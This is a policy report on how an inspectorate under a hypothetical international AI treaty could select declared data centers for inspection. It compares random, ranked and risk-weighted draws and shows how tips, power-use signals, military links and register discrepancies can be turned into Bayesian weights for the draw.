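# Risk-weighted and random selection of AI facilities for inspection

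## The selection decision and what has been proposed for AI data centers

Training and running advanced AI models takes large numbers of specialized chips, which companies and governments keep in data centers. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would restrict how owners use those chips. Under most of the proposals, each state would report where its chips are, and inspectors would visit to check. Visits cost money and qualified inspectors are scarce, so an inspectorate may reach only some of the reported sites in a year. It then needs a selection rule, a procedure for choosing which sites to visit. It may choose sites at random, choose those it has most reason to suspect, or combine the two methods, and a government that intends to cheat would benefit from knowing which approach it uses.

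The proposals were written for possible future agreements. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, which Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari wrote after a workshop at Uppsala University in April 2026, treats an AI treaty as hypothetical and sets aside whether relations between the United States and China would allow one. The evidence on how to choose sites therefore comes from drafts, older inspectorates and arithmetic.

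### From declaration to visit

The process begins with a declaration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which each state would report every cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, Nvidia data-center chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The state would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where these exist, and the connections between them, and would have to update the list at least every 90 days. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a similar document, modeled on the itemized list of nuclear material that a facility submits to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. It would also cover ordinary processors, memory,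 storage, networking equipment and cooling, and would stay confidential. Krawec rated its feasibility low for now because it depends on a central body with the power to demand it.

A declared site is a data center or other facility that a state has reported as holding AI chips covered by an agreement. The inspectorate is the body that chooses sites and sends inspectors. It may be an international organization or the other party to a treaty, and past treaties suggest that the choice depends a good deal on the number of parties. In a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties relied on the parties to inspect each other 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution in 47% of cases.

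*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes several ways an operator could cheat at a declared site. The operator might leave unreported chips in plain sight among the reported ones, put them in a room with some other declared purpose, or move them around the building ahead of the inspectors. The operator might also remove reported chips. To detect removal, inspectors could pick a random sample of serial numbers from the register and ask to see those chips, a method Baker took from earlier work on AI verification.

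Even a small sample can reveal missing chips. If 5% of the listed chips at a large site are missing, a random sample of 32 will include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. If only 1% are missing, the probability falls to about 27.5%. The find rate, which is the chance that an inspection of a violating site finds the violation, therefore depends on the size of the violation as well as on how carefully the inspectors look.

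Choosing which building to inspect is separate from choosing which chips to sample inside it, although both can involve a lottery. The rule for choosing buildings sets each site's selection probability, which is the chance that inspectors visit it in a given year. If an inspectorate visits 20 different declared sites a year, the selection probabilities of all declared sites add up to 20 under any rule, so raising the probability for one site means lowering it elsewhere.

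A uniform draw gives every declared site the same selection probability. Ranked selection uses chance only to break ties. The inspectorate scores the sites and works down from the highest score until it has used up the year's inspections, so lower-ranked sites have no chance of a visit unless the scores change. A risk-weighted draw is also random but gives sites with higher risk scores higher selection probabilities. The scores might reflect intelligence tips, military links, anomalous power use or past discrepancies in the register. An unremarkable commercial data center can still be selected in a year when a suspicious one is not.

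A random floor guarantees every declared site a minimum selection probability, whatever its risk score. A selection rule that combines such a floor with risk-based targeting is a mixed design.

An inspectorate makes for-cause inspections because of a specific suspicion about one site, separately from the routine draw. Arms control treaties often provide for them as challenge inspections, which one state requests against another. The two kinds of inspection are less separate in practice than on paper, since the same inspectors may have to do both. If for-cause visits count against the same annual allowance, each one leaves one fewer visit for the routine draw.

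Selection rules can be compared on two measures. Expected detection is the chance that a year's inspections find a violation, averaged over the sites where the inspectorate believes it may be. Lowest-site detection is the chance of finding a violation at the site inspectors are least likely to visit. Expected detection is the relevant measure if the violator chose a site without regard to the inspectors, while lowest-site detection applies to a violator who has worked out the inspection pattern and can act on it. Much of the disagreement about targeting is over which of these violators an inspectorate should prepare for.

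### The limit to declared sites

No method of choosing among declared sites can find a site that a state never declared. This limitation has mattered in nuclear inspections. Baker found no case in which a state had diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, the standard inspection arrangement for states without nuclear weapons, though Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to. But the same system, built around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

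The IAEA mostly learned of undeclared nuclear facilities from outside sources. Baker counted four states in which it investigated what turned out to be such facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it used exceptional powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the Gulf War. Nearly all of these cases were in states that had not accepted the stronger inspection rights the IAEA introduced in the 1990s, so they may understate what a modern inspectorate could do on its own.

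Inspecting declared sites still helps, because if cheating there becomes too risky, a violator has to build and supply a hidden site, which is expensive and, for a large project, conspicuous. Scher and colleagues judged that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They were unsure about 1,000 chips, and thought that clusters below 100 might be quite difficult to find. Satellites, chip tracking, informants and for-cause inspections have to find the hidden sites, so a selection rule can be judged only on what happens at the declared ones.

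### A running example

Suppose a state has declared 100 sites and the inspectorate can make 20 inspections a year, each at a different site. There is one violation among the 100 sites. The find rate is 80%, so inspectors who visit the violating site miss the violation one time in five. Using the information it holds, the inspectorate has sorted the sites into three groups and assigned each site a probability of having the violation.

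| Group | Number of sites | Probability at each site | Probability for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 5% | 50% |
| Middle | 30 | 1% | 30% |
| Unflagged | 60 | one third of 1% | 20% |
| All declared sites | 100 | | 100% |

A flagged site is fifteen times as likely as an unflagged one to hold the violation, but each flagged site still has only a 5% chance of holding it. There are so many unflagged sites that the inspectorate thinks there is a 20% chance the violation is at one of them.

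The numbers are illustrative, and they simplify the inspectorate's task by assuming that every inspection costs the same and that inspectors do equally well everywhere. The 80% find rate is particularly open to question. Arms inspectors would be familiar with work like counting chips against a register, but establishing what the chips have been computing is much harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-center computation with the means available today, but thought they could after five years of serious effort. An 80% find rate for violations of such rules assumes that this effort has succeeded.

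### What the proposals specify

Proposals for AI verification tend to describe what inspectors would do at a data center in far more detail than how that data center would be chosen. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes how inspectors would match chip identifiers against the declared inventory, read activity logs, check that total computing power stays below an agreed limit and look for tampering. It also describes how an operator might respond by hiding hardware or falsifying the logs.

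On the frequency of visits, they pointed to New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. That is close to the 20 in the running example, and it is a useful but fragile precedent for rival powers accepting a small, fixed number of highly structured visits. Baker recounts that the two sides suspended the inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that Russia then suspended its participation in the treaty after invading Ukraine. A quota sets only the number of visits. Two inspectorates with the same 18 inspections could use them very differently, with one drawing lots and the other returning every year to the same few military sites.

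Baker came closer to a rule for using chance. He sketched a scheme, which he stressed was not a policy suggestion, to show what inspectors could do with methods already familiar from nuclear arms control. It included short-notice visits at random times, random samples of chips within a site, and challenge inspections to resolve suspicions about particular locations. All three make an inspection harder to prepare for, but random timing does not determine how visits are distributed among sites. An inspectorate could arrive unannounced on an unpredictable day and still visit only the same ten sites.

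A simpler criterion is size. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argued that data-center inspections should concentrate on the largest clusters only, and that inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring equipment. His reasons were partly political, since companies fear for their trade secrets and on-site inspection was an obstacle in arms control for decades. The proposal also assumes that frontier training will continue to require huge, visible and expensive installations. He conceded that advances in distributed training, in which several smaller data centers work together on one model, would weaken the case.

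Harack and colleagues started from the opposite premise. They made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training across many locations with little loss of efficiency, and concluded that verification has to reach small data centers as well as large ones. Inspecting only the largest clusters amounts to ranking sites by size and giving those below a cut-off no chance of selection. This loses nothing if large-scale training is impossible below the cut-off, but if it is possible, a violator can avoid inspection by using the smaller sites. An inspectorate that is unsure which premise will hold therefore has a reason to keep some chance of inspecting smaller sites, at least until the technical question is clearer.

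Belfield also argued for random audits alongside a register that would track advanced chips from factory to data center. A data center capable of frontier training needs so many chips, he reasoned, that random audits would probably catch evidence of diversion without checking every chip or every seller. This argument is persuasive where a violation leaves traces in many places, because each audit is another chance to find one. It applies poorly to the running example, where the evidence is at one of 100 sites and visits to the other 99 reveal nothing.

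Export control enforcement already faces the same shortage of inspectors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces American controls on exported AI chips, and its tools include end-use checks on the foreign recipients of controlled goods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes BIS as having a relatively small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but in Avellar's view this would not fully close the gap even if Congress granted it. She recommends on-site inspection only for high-risk exports, because it is effective but too laborious to be routine. A less laborious technique could act as the first line of detection. A trusted server sends a signal to a chip, and the delay in the reply indicates roughly where the chip is. An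 anomaly would then prompt a video inspection or a visit.

In the summary of her recommendations, Avellar does not specify whether BIS currently chooses which recipients to check by score, by lot or by the judgment of individual officers. The State Department's Blue Lantern program for arms exports, which Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent, has well-defined stages for checks (before the license, between license and shipment, and after delivery), but these stages do not determine which transactions are checked. Reserving visits for high-risk exports saves resources, but an export that looks ordinary on paper will probably never be inspected, and a competent smuggler will try to make the paperwork look ordinary.

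Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed a similar sequence for a treaty. Continuous monitoring would come first, using data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with measurements volunteered by operators. On-site inspections would follow when an anomaly or a member state's request prompted them, and top-tier facilities would also receive routine visits. Their most distinctive suggestion is to have certain computing anomalies trigger a for-cause inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. They suggest this because states have historically declined to demand a challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspected violator.

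In the draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, an Executive Council approves challenge inspections. Its initial members would be the United States and China, and its proactive decisions need consensus. If that requirement extends to challenge inspections, either country could block a visit to its own data centers. Automatic triggers would avoid the veto, but inspectors might still have to choose among sites. If monitoring detected 35 anomalies in a year when the inspectorate could make only 20 visits, someone would have to decide which 15 not to inspect, and the Uppsala outline gives no order of priority. It also provides for no routine visits to lower-tier sites that trigger no alarm.

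Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would avoid choosing which facilities to inspect by requiring states to accept continuous on-site verification at every declared cluster. Verification would use some combination of resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips and reruns of declared workloads. Where these methods cannot provide enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. The draft also bars states from spreading their chips over so many locations that monitoring becomes infeasible, and it lets the treaty's technical body require further consolidation.

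If this worked, selection among declared sites would largely stop mattering. The obstacle is staffing. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. At that rate, 100 data centers would need 200 inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, where thirty American inspectors lived beside the plant for thirteen years. At that rate, 100 data centers would need 3,000. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 inspectors worldwide. Recruiting AI inspectors would also be harder than recruiting chemical weapons inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers in frontier AI. Cameras and sensors could replace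 many of these inspectors, but Scher and colleagues doubt that current remote technology is secure enough to rely on without people on site.

Even their draft does not treat all sites alike. The technical body would vary its methods according to how likely a cluster is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. A former frontier training center, for example, might be monitored more closely than an ordinary data center. Sensitive facilities might rely more on automated methods and give foreign inspectors less physical access. The concession is sensible if military and intelligence agencies are to accept the treaty, but it means that a military link could reduce scrutiny of a site even though an inspectorate might consider that link a reason to look more closely.

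## Turning tips, military links, power anomalies and past discrepancies into weights

An inspectorate that wants to visit suspicious sites more often has to quantify its suspicion of each site. It can use Bayes' rule to convert each piece of evidence into a change in the probability that the site holds the violation, then base the site's weight in the draw on that probability. This is better than adding one point for each piece of evidence, which would treat a typing error in a chip register and a warning from an engineer at the site as equally serious.

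### Scoring a site

The calculation starts from a base rate, the probability the inspectorate assigns to a site before looking at any signals. In the running example, there is one violation among 100 sites, so with no other information each site starts at 1%. Sites with enough chips for a prohibited training run might start higher, as long as the inspectorate does not count their size again as a signal.

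Each signal then needs a likelihood ratio, which is how often the signal appears at violating sites divided by how often it appears at compliant ones. If a power anomaly appears at 60% of violating sites and 5% of compliant sites, its ratio is 60 ÷ 5, or 12. A signal equally common at both has a ratio of 1 and should not change a site's weight, even if it looks alarming.

The ratios multiply odds, so the base rate must first be converted to odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The power anomaly raises the odds to 12 to 99, which is a probability of 12 ÷ 111, or about 11%. If there is also an independent tip about the same site, with a ratio of 5, the odds become 60 to 99 and the probability about 38%. A normal power reading lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.4%, because violating sites show no anomaly 40% of the time and compliant sites 95% of the time, a ratio of 0.42.

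A site flagged by the power signal still has an 89% chance of being compliant, even though the signal is 12 times more common at violating sites, because there are 99 compliant sites and only one violating site. The signal alone flags 5% of the compliant sites, or about five on average, and has a 60% chance of flagging the violating one. If the inspectorate took a fresh reading every month, with the same 5% false-alarm rate each time, it would collect about 59 false alarms a year, three times its 20 inspections.

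Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent, so that a compliant site with a power anomaly is no more likely to attract a tip than any other compliant site, and likewise for violating sites. Signals often overlap. The informant may have seen the same electricity data, or two intelligence services may have relied on the same defector. The ratio for the tip should then compare violating and compliant sites only among those that already show the anomaly. If the informant reports every anomaly, that ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 11%. If the overlap is partial and can't be measured, raising the ratio to a power between 0 and 1 gives a rough discount. For example, taking the square root reduces a ratio of 5 to about 2.2, which gives a probability of 21%.

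When signals arrive for many sites at once, the inspectorate has to make the probabilities consistent with each other. If there is exactly one violation, the inspectorate multiplies each site's base rate by its combined ratio and divides by the total over all sites. The three groups in the running example could have arisen this way if every site started at 1% and the combined ratio was 5 for the ten flagged sites, 1 for the thirty in the middle and one third for the sixty unflagged ones. The products already add up to 100%, so they are the probabilities given earlier, 5%, 1% and one third of 1%.

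Finding the ratios is harder than doing the arithmetic, because nobody has a record of past violations by AI data centers from which to calculate them. Nuclear inspectors have had a similar problem with undeclared activities. Budlong argued in *Expert elicitation and the problem of detecting undeclared activities*, a Los Alamos paper, that structured expert judgment was the only suitable tool for estimating the probability of detecting such activities, and that inspectors could test and adjust the estimates over time. Most ratios for an AI agreement would also have to start as expert judgments, and they should be given as ranges. If experts can say only that the ratio for a power anomaly is between 4 and 20, the probability of a violation after an anomaly is between about 4% and 17%.

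### Power use

Power is the signal with the most published measurements, but a site's total electricity use is a poor guide to how much computing it has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work an operator could hide without making the total look suspicious. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls, so a dishonest operator can run the declared job with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for a hidden one.

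On Nvidia's A100 chips, the upper bound on hidden work was 116% of the most the machine could do in that period using its declared number format. The bound can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. It combines the best conditions for the cheater, which a single real schedule might not achieve together. Still, a schedule designed to match the expected energy hid at least 41%. Tighter conditions, including the right to rerun the declared work at an observed operating point, reduced the bound to about 6%.

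These measurements covered a single type of chip. In a data center with several generations of chips, each generation uses a different amount of energy per operation, so total energy use changes whenever the operator moves work from old machines to new ones. The weather affects cooling, and a new customer can change the load overnight. An inspectorate that looks only for unusual totals should therefore expect many innocent anomalies.

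The timing of power use is more informative. Each training step is a burst of computation followed by a pause while the chips exchange results, so power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations where the operator was not hiding anything, it detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs a meter outside the operator's control that takes at least two readings a second and averages each reading over no more than half a second, so ordinary billing data would not be enough.

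A likelihood ratio of 96 would raise the probability of a violation from a base rate of 1% to 49%. But a day has 288 five-minute windows, so a compliant site would set off about three false alarms daily. To deal with this, Kimpson and colleagues combined the windows into a single test for the whole run, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Over a day, the test detected at least 87% of runs, even under the best disguise they found. In theory, that gives a likelihood ratio of 870, which would raise the probability of a violation from 1% to 90%.

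No inspectorate should use that number yet. The power traces came from a model, and the false-alarm rate describes sites that are running chatbots and similar services as declared. Other work with a regular cycle also triggers the detector. If 5% of compliant sites ran such work, the false-alarm rate would be about 5.1%, the ratio would fall to 17 and the probability to 15%. The ratio then depends almost entirely on how common such work is at compliant sites, which nobody has measured across real data centers. The signal is also useless at sites permitted to train, because lawful training produces the same power pattern.

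An operator can suppress the rhythm, but of the eight disguises in the study, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector for long. Its strongest form hid up to 73% of five-minute windows without slowing the chips, but small-scale training then took 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. Planting a false signal looks easier. An operator could run a cyclical dummy load at a few innocent sites so that inspectors use up their visits there.

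Sensors closer to the chips produce cleaner data. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) used a current probe sampling ten million times a second and separated training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. When he disguised training as inference in four ways, a hardened detector still caught at least 99% of it in three of the four cases. To calculate a likelihood ratio, an inspectorate would need separate miss and false-alarm rates for the mix of work its own sites do, not just overall accuracy.

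The chips' internal counters are easier to read, but they are part of hardware the operator controls. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested a classifier on 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised. Kimpson and colleagues quote its accuracy as 98.2% overall and 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised cases. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that classifying chip activity from power use would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state. The 2026 results are more encouraging, but none comes from a test in which a state tried to deceive a meter at a working data center.

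Satellites can detect some on-site power generation without the operator's help. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports that a NASA instrument detected exhaust from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis with nearly 1 gigawatt of computing demand. This method could reveal generation that a meter on the grid connection would miss. But smaller sites may be harder to detect, because each pixel covers about 2 by 4.5 kilometers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site with 10,000 H100-class chips draws only about 10 megawatts, about a hundredth of Colossus 2's computing demand. A site on ordinary grid power has no exhaust to detect.

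Thermal imaging adds little at a declared site, since heat shows that machines are running, which the operator has already declared. It might reveal activity in a hall the operator describes as empty. At least over water, thermal sensors involve a trade-off between image detail and temperature measurement. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes a commercial satellite with 3.5-meter resolution that lacks the paired infrared channels needed to measure absolute sea temperature, while instruments with those channels have much coarser resolution.

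Images also go out of date. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) estimates power capacity from floor area, and its listed sources of error include addresses that point to the wrong campus building and old imagery. An apparent anomaly may come from a new building missing from the analyst's map. An anomaly in meter readings should lose weight within weeks unless it continues, because a run that ended in March may leave little to find in October.

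### Tips

A tip may come from an employee, a foreign intelligence service or a rival company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found that whistleblower programs and staff interviews need relatively little preparation, but that their effectiveness is unclear. It depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they can lie. Scher and Thiergart thought both methods were likely to be effective. A large project has many potential informants, but a violation that needs only a few trusted engineers may have none, so the likelihood ratio for receiving no tips should stay close to 1.

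When a tip arrives, the inspectorate has to estimate how often its source would accuse a compliant site. The source's general honesty is not enough to go on, because that rate can vary by type of site. Suppose a rival government reports 25% of violating sites and 5% of compliant ones, which gives the ratio of 5 used above. The same government may be especially curious about military laboratories. If it reports 30% of the violating laboratories and 20% of the compliant ones, its ratio for laboratories is only 1.5, and its tip raises a 1% base rate to about 1.5%. When an accuser would gain from the inspection itself, the inspectorate needs a separate, lower ratio for the sites that accuser most wants to see.

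Tips can also be mistaken or malicious, since an employee may misread a lawful project or resent a manager. A violator can plant a tip about another site to occupy the inspectors. It can also suppress real tips by dividing the work so that few employees understand it, or by threatening those who do. Corroboration protects against planted tips only when the sources are independent, and an inspectorate often cannot check this because intelligence services conceal their sources.

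Evidence that an accuser will not show is harder to weigh. Baker and colleagues list national intelligence among the methods that states could use on their own, but note that it is hard for third parties to verify. An inspectorate could cap the ratio for an unsupported accusation at, say, 2, and raise the cap when the accuser supplies something testable, such as a room number or a delivery date. The cap makes detection somewhat less likely when the hidden evidence is good, but it prevents governments from pushing a site to the top of the list just by claiming to have secret evidence.

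How quickly a tip goes out of date depends on what it describes. A tip about the location of a few crates of chips may be out of date in days, while one about the purpose of a building may stay accurate for years. One simple rule is to take the square root of the tip's ratio after each fixed period. With a period of six months, a ratio of 5 falls to 2.2 after half a year and 1.5 after a year, so an old accusation gradually stops affecting the site's weight.

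### Military links

A military link is usually weak evidence that a site is breaking the rules. Armed forces use data centers for payroll, logistics and weather forecasts, and large cloud companies sell to both defense ministries and civilian customers. The link may be a better guide to how much damage a violation there would do. The inspectorate should record this potential damage separately, as consequence, because it doesn't indicate how likely a violation is.

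A reasonable inspection priority for a site is the probability of a violation, multiplied by its consequence and by the find rate, which is the chance that an inspection detects a violation if there is one. A commercial site with a probability of 5%, a consequence of 1 and the usual find rate of 80% has a priority of 0.04. A military site with a probability of 1%, a consequence of 10 and a find rate of 40%, because its guards restrict the inspectors' access, also has a priority of 0.04, so the two sites deserve equal attention.

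If the inspectorate confused the two quantities and treated the tenfold consequence as a likelihood ratio, it would record a probability of about 9% for a military site against which it had no evidence. Officials might then treat that number as grounds for suspicion and demand a for-cause visit. The inspectorate would also be unable to learn from its results, because inspections can show over time whether violations were as common as predicted, but not whether a violation would have been ten times as harmful.

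A military link sometimes affects the probability of a violation. Baker and colleagues include limits on military uses among the rules that states might want to verify, and a military customer makes a violation of such a rule more plausible. Ownership can matter too. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from a Washington think tank, suggested more chip inspections for buyers with a heightened smuggling risk and fewer for trusted firms.

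Weights based on military links depend on knowing who a site's owner or customer is. A ministry can hide its role behind a shell company or buy computing time through an ordinary reseller, so the visible links may be the ones nobody saw a need to hide. Ownership records usually change slowly, but a cloud contract can begin or end with no visible change at the building. The inspectorate would need to recheck each link every year so that a single contract does not raise a site's weight permanently.

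### Past discrepancies

A discrepancy is a difference between what the operator declared and what inspectors or monitoring equipment found. It is clerical if every chip is accounted for after a check, as when a technician mistypes a serial number or registers a replacement late. It is material if it could be part of a violation, and the clearest case is chips that the operator cannot show inspectors.

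Clerical errors will be common. CNAS estimated that about 5% of A100 chips fail each year in heavy data-center use. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips replaces about 500 a year, so a register updated every 90 days could be wrong about some 120 chips even if nobody is hiding anything. CNAS also cited data from an older supercomputer that imply a 28% annual failure rate, at which the register could be wrong about nearly 700 chips.

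Remote location checks have the same difficulty. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* explains that a lasting change in a chip's response time could mean that someone has moved the chip or that the data center's network connection has changed.

Clerical errors and unexplained shortages therefore need different likelihood ratios. If clerical errors appear at 50% of violating sites and 40% of compliant ones, the ratio is 1.25 and a 1% base rate hardly moves. If an unexplained shortage of chips appears at 30% of violating sites and 2% of compliant ones, the ratio is 15 and the probability of a violation rises from 1% to 13%. These percentages are illustrative, but the difference between the ratios is the reason to investigate an error before scoring it. A violator may keep untidy records so that a real shortage looks like one more mistake. Clean records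 are also weak evidence of compliance, because a careful violator will keep excellent ones. On the same figures, finding no unexplained shortage lowers the probability of a violation only from 1% to 0.7%. Inspectors also find more errors at sites they inspect more often, which biases the record against those sites.

### Past offenses and the incentive to comply

Past discrepancies can help deter violations as well as predict them. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, offered an explanation for why US firms largely complied with environmental rules even though inspections were infrequent and fines small. The regulator divides firms into a lenient group and a strict group, and inspects the strict group more often and fines it more heavily. A firm caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict group, and can return only after an inspection finds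 it in compliance. The threat of being moved gives firms a reason to comply beyond the immediate fine.

*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model. Firms in the lenient group had a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 for violations, while firms in the strict group had a 50% chance of inspection and a fine of 300. Complying cost 200 each period. A firm that violated in the strict group therefore paid an average of 150 per period in fines, less than the cost of complying. But complying also gave it a 45% chance of returning to the lenient group each period, because it had a 50% chance of being inspected and, if inspected, a 90% chance of release.

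With future costs discounted by 10% a period, a firm in the strict group that complies until its release can expect total costs of about 877, compared with 1,500 if it never complies. It therefore complies even though the expected fine is below the cost of compliance, an effect economists call leverage.

In the lenient group, however, the firm still does better by cheating until it is caught. Being caught there costs it the fine of 50 plus about 250 in stricter treatment later, which gives it a reason to keep a clean record. The total of about 300 is six times the fine alone, but with a 20% chance of inspection the expected penalty is only about 60, far below the 200 that compliance costs. In the model, only firms whose compliance cost is below the expected fine in the lenient group comply all the time.

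In *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Friesen (2001) found that dividing firms into a strict and a lenient group has no advantage over inspecting everyone at the same rate if the goal is full compliance, because a firm that always complies has nothing to fear from the strict group. Targeting saves inspections only when the regulator will accept partial compliance. She found that moving firms into the strict group at random, and never inspecting the lenient one, would save even more, but this is infeasible when the compliance target or the cost of complying is high.

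An AI agreement would probably contain both sorts of obligation. Late register updates at a few sites are tolerable, and leverage could make them rarer at low cost. A single prohibited training run may defeat the purpose of the agreement, so the inspectorate cannot rely on leverage to prevent it. Harrington's firm also decides for itself whether to comply, whereas a government may control all 100 declared sites and can place a violation at one with a clean record. To deter this, the inspectorate would have to respond to a material discrepancy at one site by raising the weights of the government's other sites too.

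The evidence for leverage is fairly good in its original setting. Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students play the game. With the numbers above, students complied 11% of the time in the lenient group and 63% of the time in the strict group, a difference in the predicted direction but smaller than the model implies. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated a model of American air-pollution enforcement, in which repeat offenders face higher fines and a special designation. They calculated that pollution damages would be 164% higher without that escalation, for the same total fines.

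*Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox* offers another possible explanation for the same pattern, which is that the regulator tolerates violations in some areas in return for better compliance elsewhere. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the original results may not hold when the regulator does not know each firm's compliance costs.

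Inspectors' mistakes also weaken the scheme. *Measurement error and state-dependent pollution control enforcement* (Harford, 1991) models errors that affect both fines and movement between groups. Cason and Gangadharan describe an extreme case from an earlier model, which added a third group for habitual offenders that firms could never leave. If inspectors sometimes mistake compliant firms for violators, every firm eventually ends up in that group and is inspected every period, so inspections are no longer targeted. Only material discrepancies should therefore raise a site's weight for long, and a few clean inspections should bring it back down.

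### When a signal justifies a for-cause visit

Most signals should only change a site's weight in the routine draw. A for-cause visit amounts to a public accusation, so it needs a higher standard. The inspectorate should make one when the probability of a violation, times the chance that inspectors would find it, times the value of finding it, exceeds the visit's total downside, including the routine inspection given up and the political damage if there is no violation.

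Suppose the full cost is one fifth of the value of finding a violation. With a find rate of 80%, the threshold is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25%. In the worked example, the power anomaly alone (11%) falls below the threshold, but the anomaly and the independent tip together (38%) exceed it. If the parties regarded for-cause visits as routine and the cost fell to one twentieth, the threshold would be about 6%, and the anomaly alone would exceed it. A treaty that makes these visits less of an accusation therefore lets inspectors act on weaker evidence.

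The threshold for a visit also falls as the potential harm from a violation rises, so a trivial signal could justify visiting a military site. If a violation there were ten times as harmful and the visit cost the same, the threshold would fall from 25% to 2.5%. The inspectorate should therefore require at least one site-specific signal, with a ratio well above 1, before it factors in the potential harm.

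As a step between the routine draw and a visit, the inspectorate can ask the operator to explain an anomaly and support the explanation with logs or a video inspection. Suppose 90% of compliant operators can do so, and 30% of violators manage it by deception. A failed explanation has a likelihood ratio of 7 and raises the probability of a violation from 11% to 46%, above the 25% threshold. A successful one lowers it to about 4%. The power signal flags five innocent sites on average, and the inquiry would clear four or five of them without a visit.

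A written inquiry gives a violator time to remove evidence, so it suits signals that inspectors can still check a month later, such as a gap in the chip register. If an informant reports that trucks will collect undeclared chips on Friday, the chips may be gone before the operator replies. The inspectorate should then weigh the burden of an immediate visit against the chance of finding anything later, and it can reasonably visit at a probability of violation that would otherwise justify only a written inquiry.

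## How much weighting raises expected detection

To calculate expected detection, the inspectorate takes each declared site, multiplies the probability that the violation is there by the site's selection probability, adds up the results and multiplies the total by the find rate:

D = f × (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p₁₀₀q₁₀₀)

Here f is the find rate, p is the probability that a given site holds the violation, and q is that site's selection probability. The p's add up to 1 and the q's to 20, the number of inspections. If the find rate varies by site, each site needs its own f inside the brackets. The formula also assumes that the violator does not react to the pattern of inspections.

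| Rule | Flagged (10 sites) | Middle (30) | Unflagged (60) | Expected detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 20% | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| Ranked selection | 100% | 33.3% | 0% | 48% |
| Draw proportional to risk | 100% | 20% | 6.7% | 45.9% |
| Draw by square root of risk | 51% | 23% | 13% | 28.2% |

The middle columns give selection probabilities. Expected detection under the proportional draw, for instance, is 0.8 × (50% × 100% + 30% × 20% + 20% × 6.7%), or 45.9%.

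Ranked selection does best because, within one year, each visit adds a fixed amount to expected detection. A visit to a flagged site adds 4 percentage points (80% of 5%), a visit to a middle site adds 0.8, and a visit to an unflagged site adds less than 0.3. The inspectorate therefore gains most by visiting the ten flagged sites first and using the other ten visits on middle sites.

The proportional draw also visits all ten flagged sites, which supply 40 of the 48 points. It differs from ranked selection only in how it allocates the other ten visits. This loses about 2 points but gives every unflagged site a one-in-fifteen chance of inspection. The square-root draw is much further behind because only about five of its 20 visits go to flagged sites, while eight go to unflagged ones.

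Weighting raises expected detection by the largest factor when inspections are scarce. With 10 visits a year, expected detection is 40% under ranked selection and 8% under a uniform draw, a fivefold difference. With 40 visits the figures are 64% and 32%, and with 100 visits both are 80% because inspectors visit every facility.

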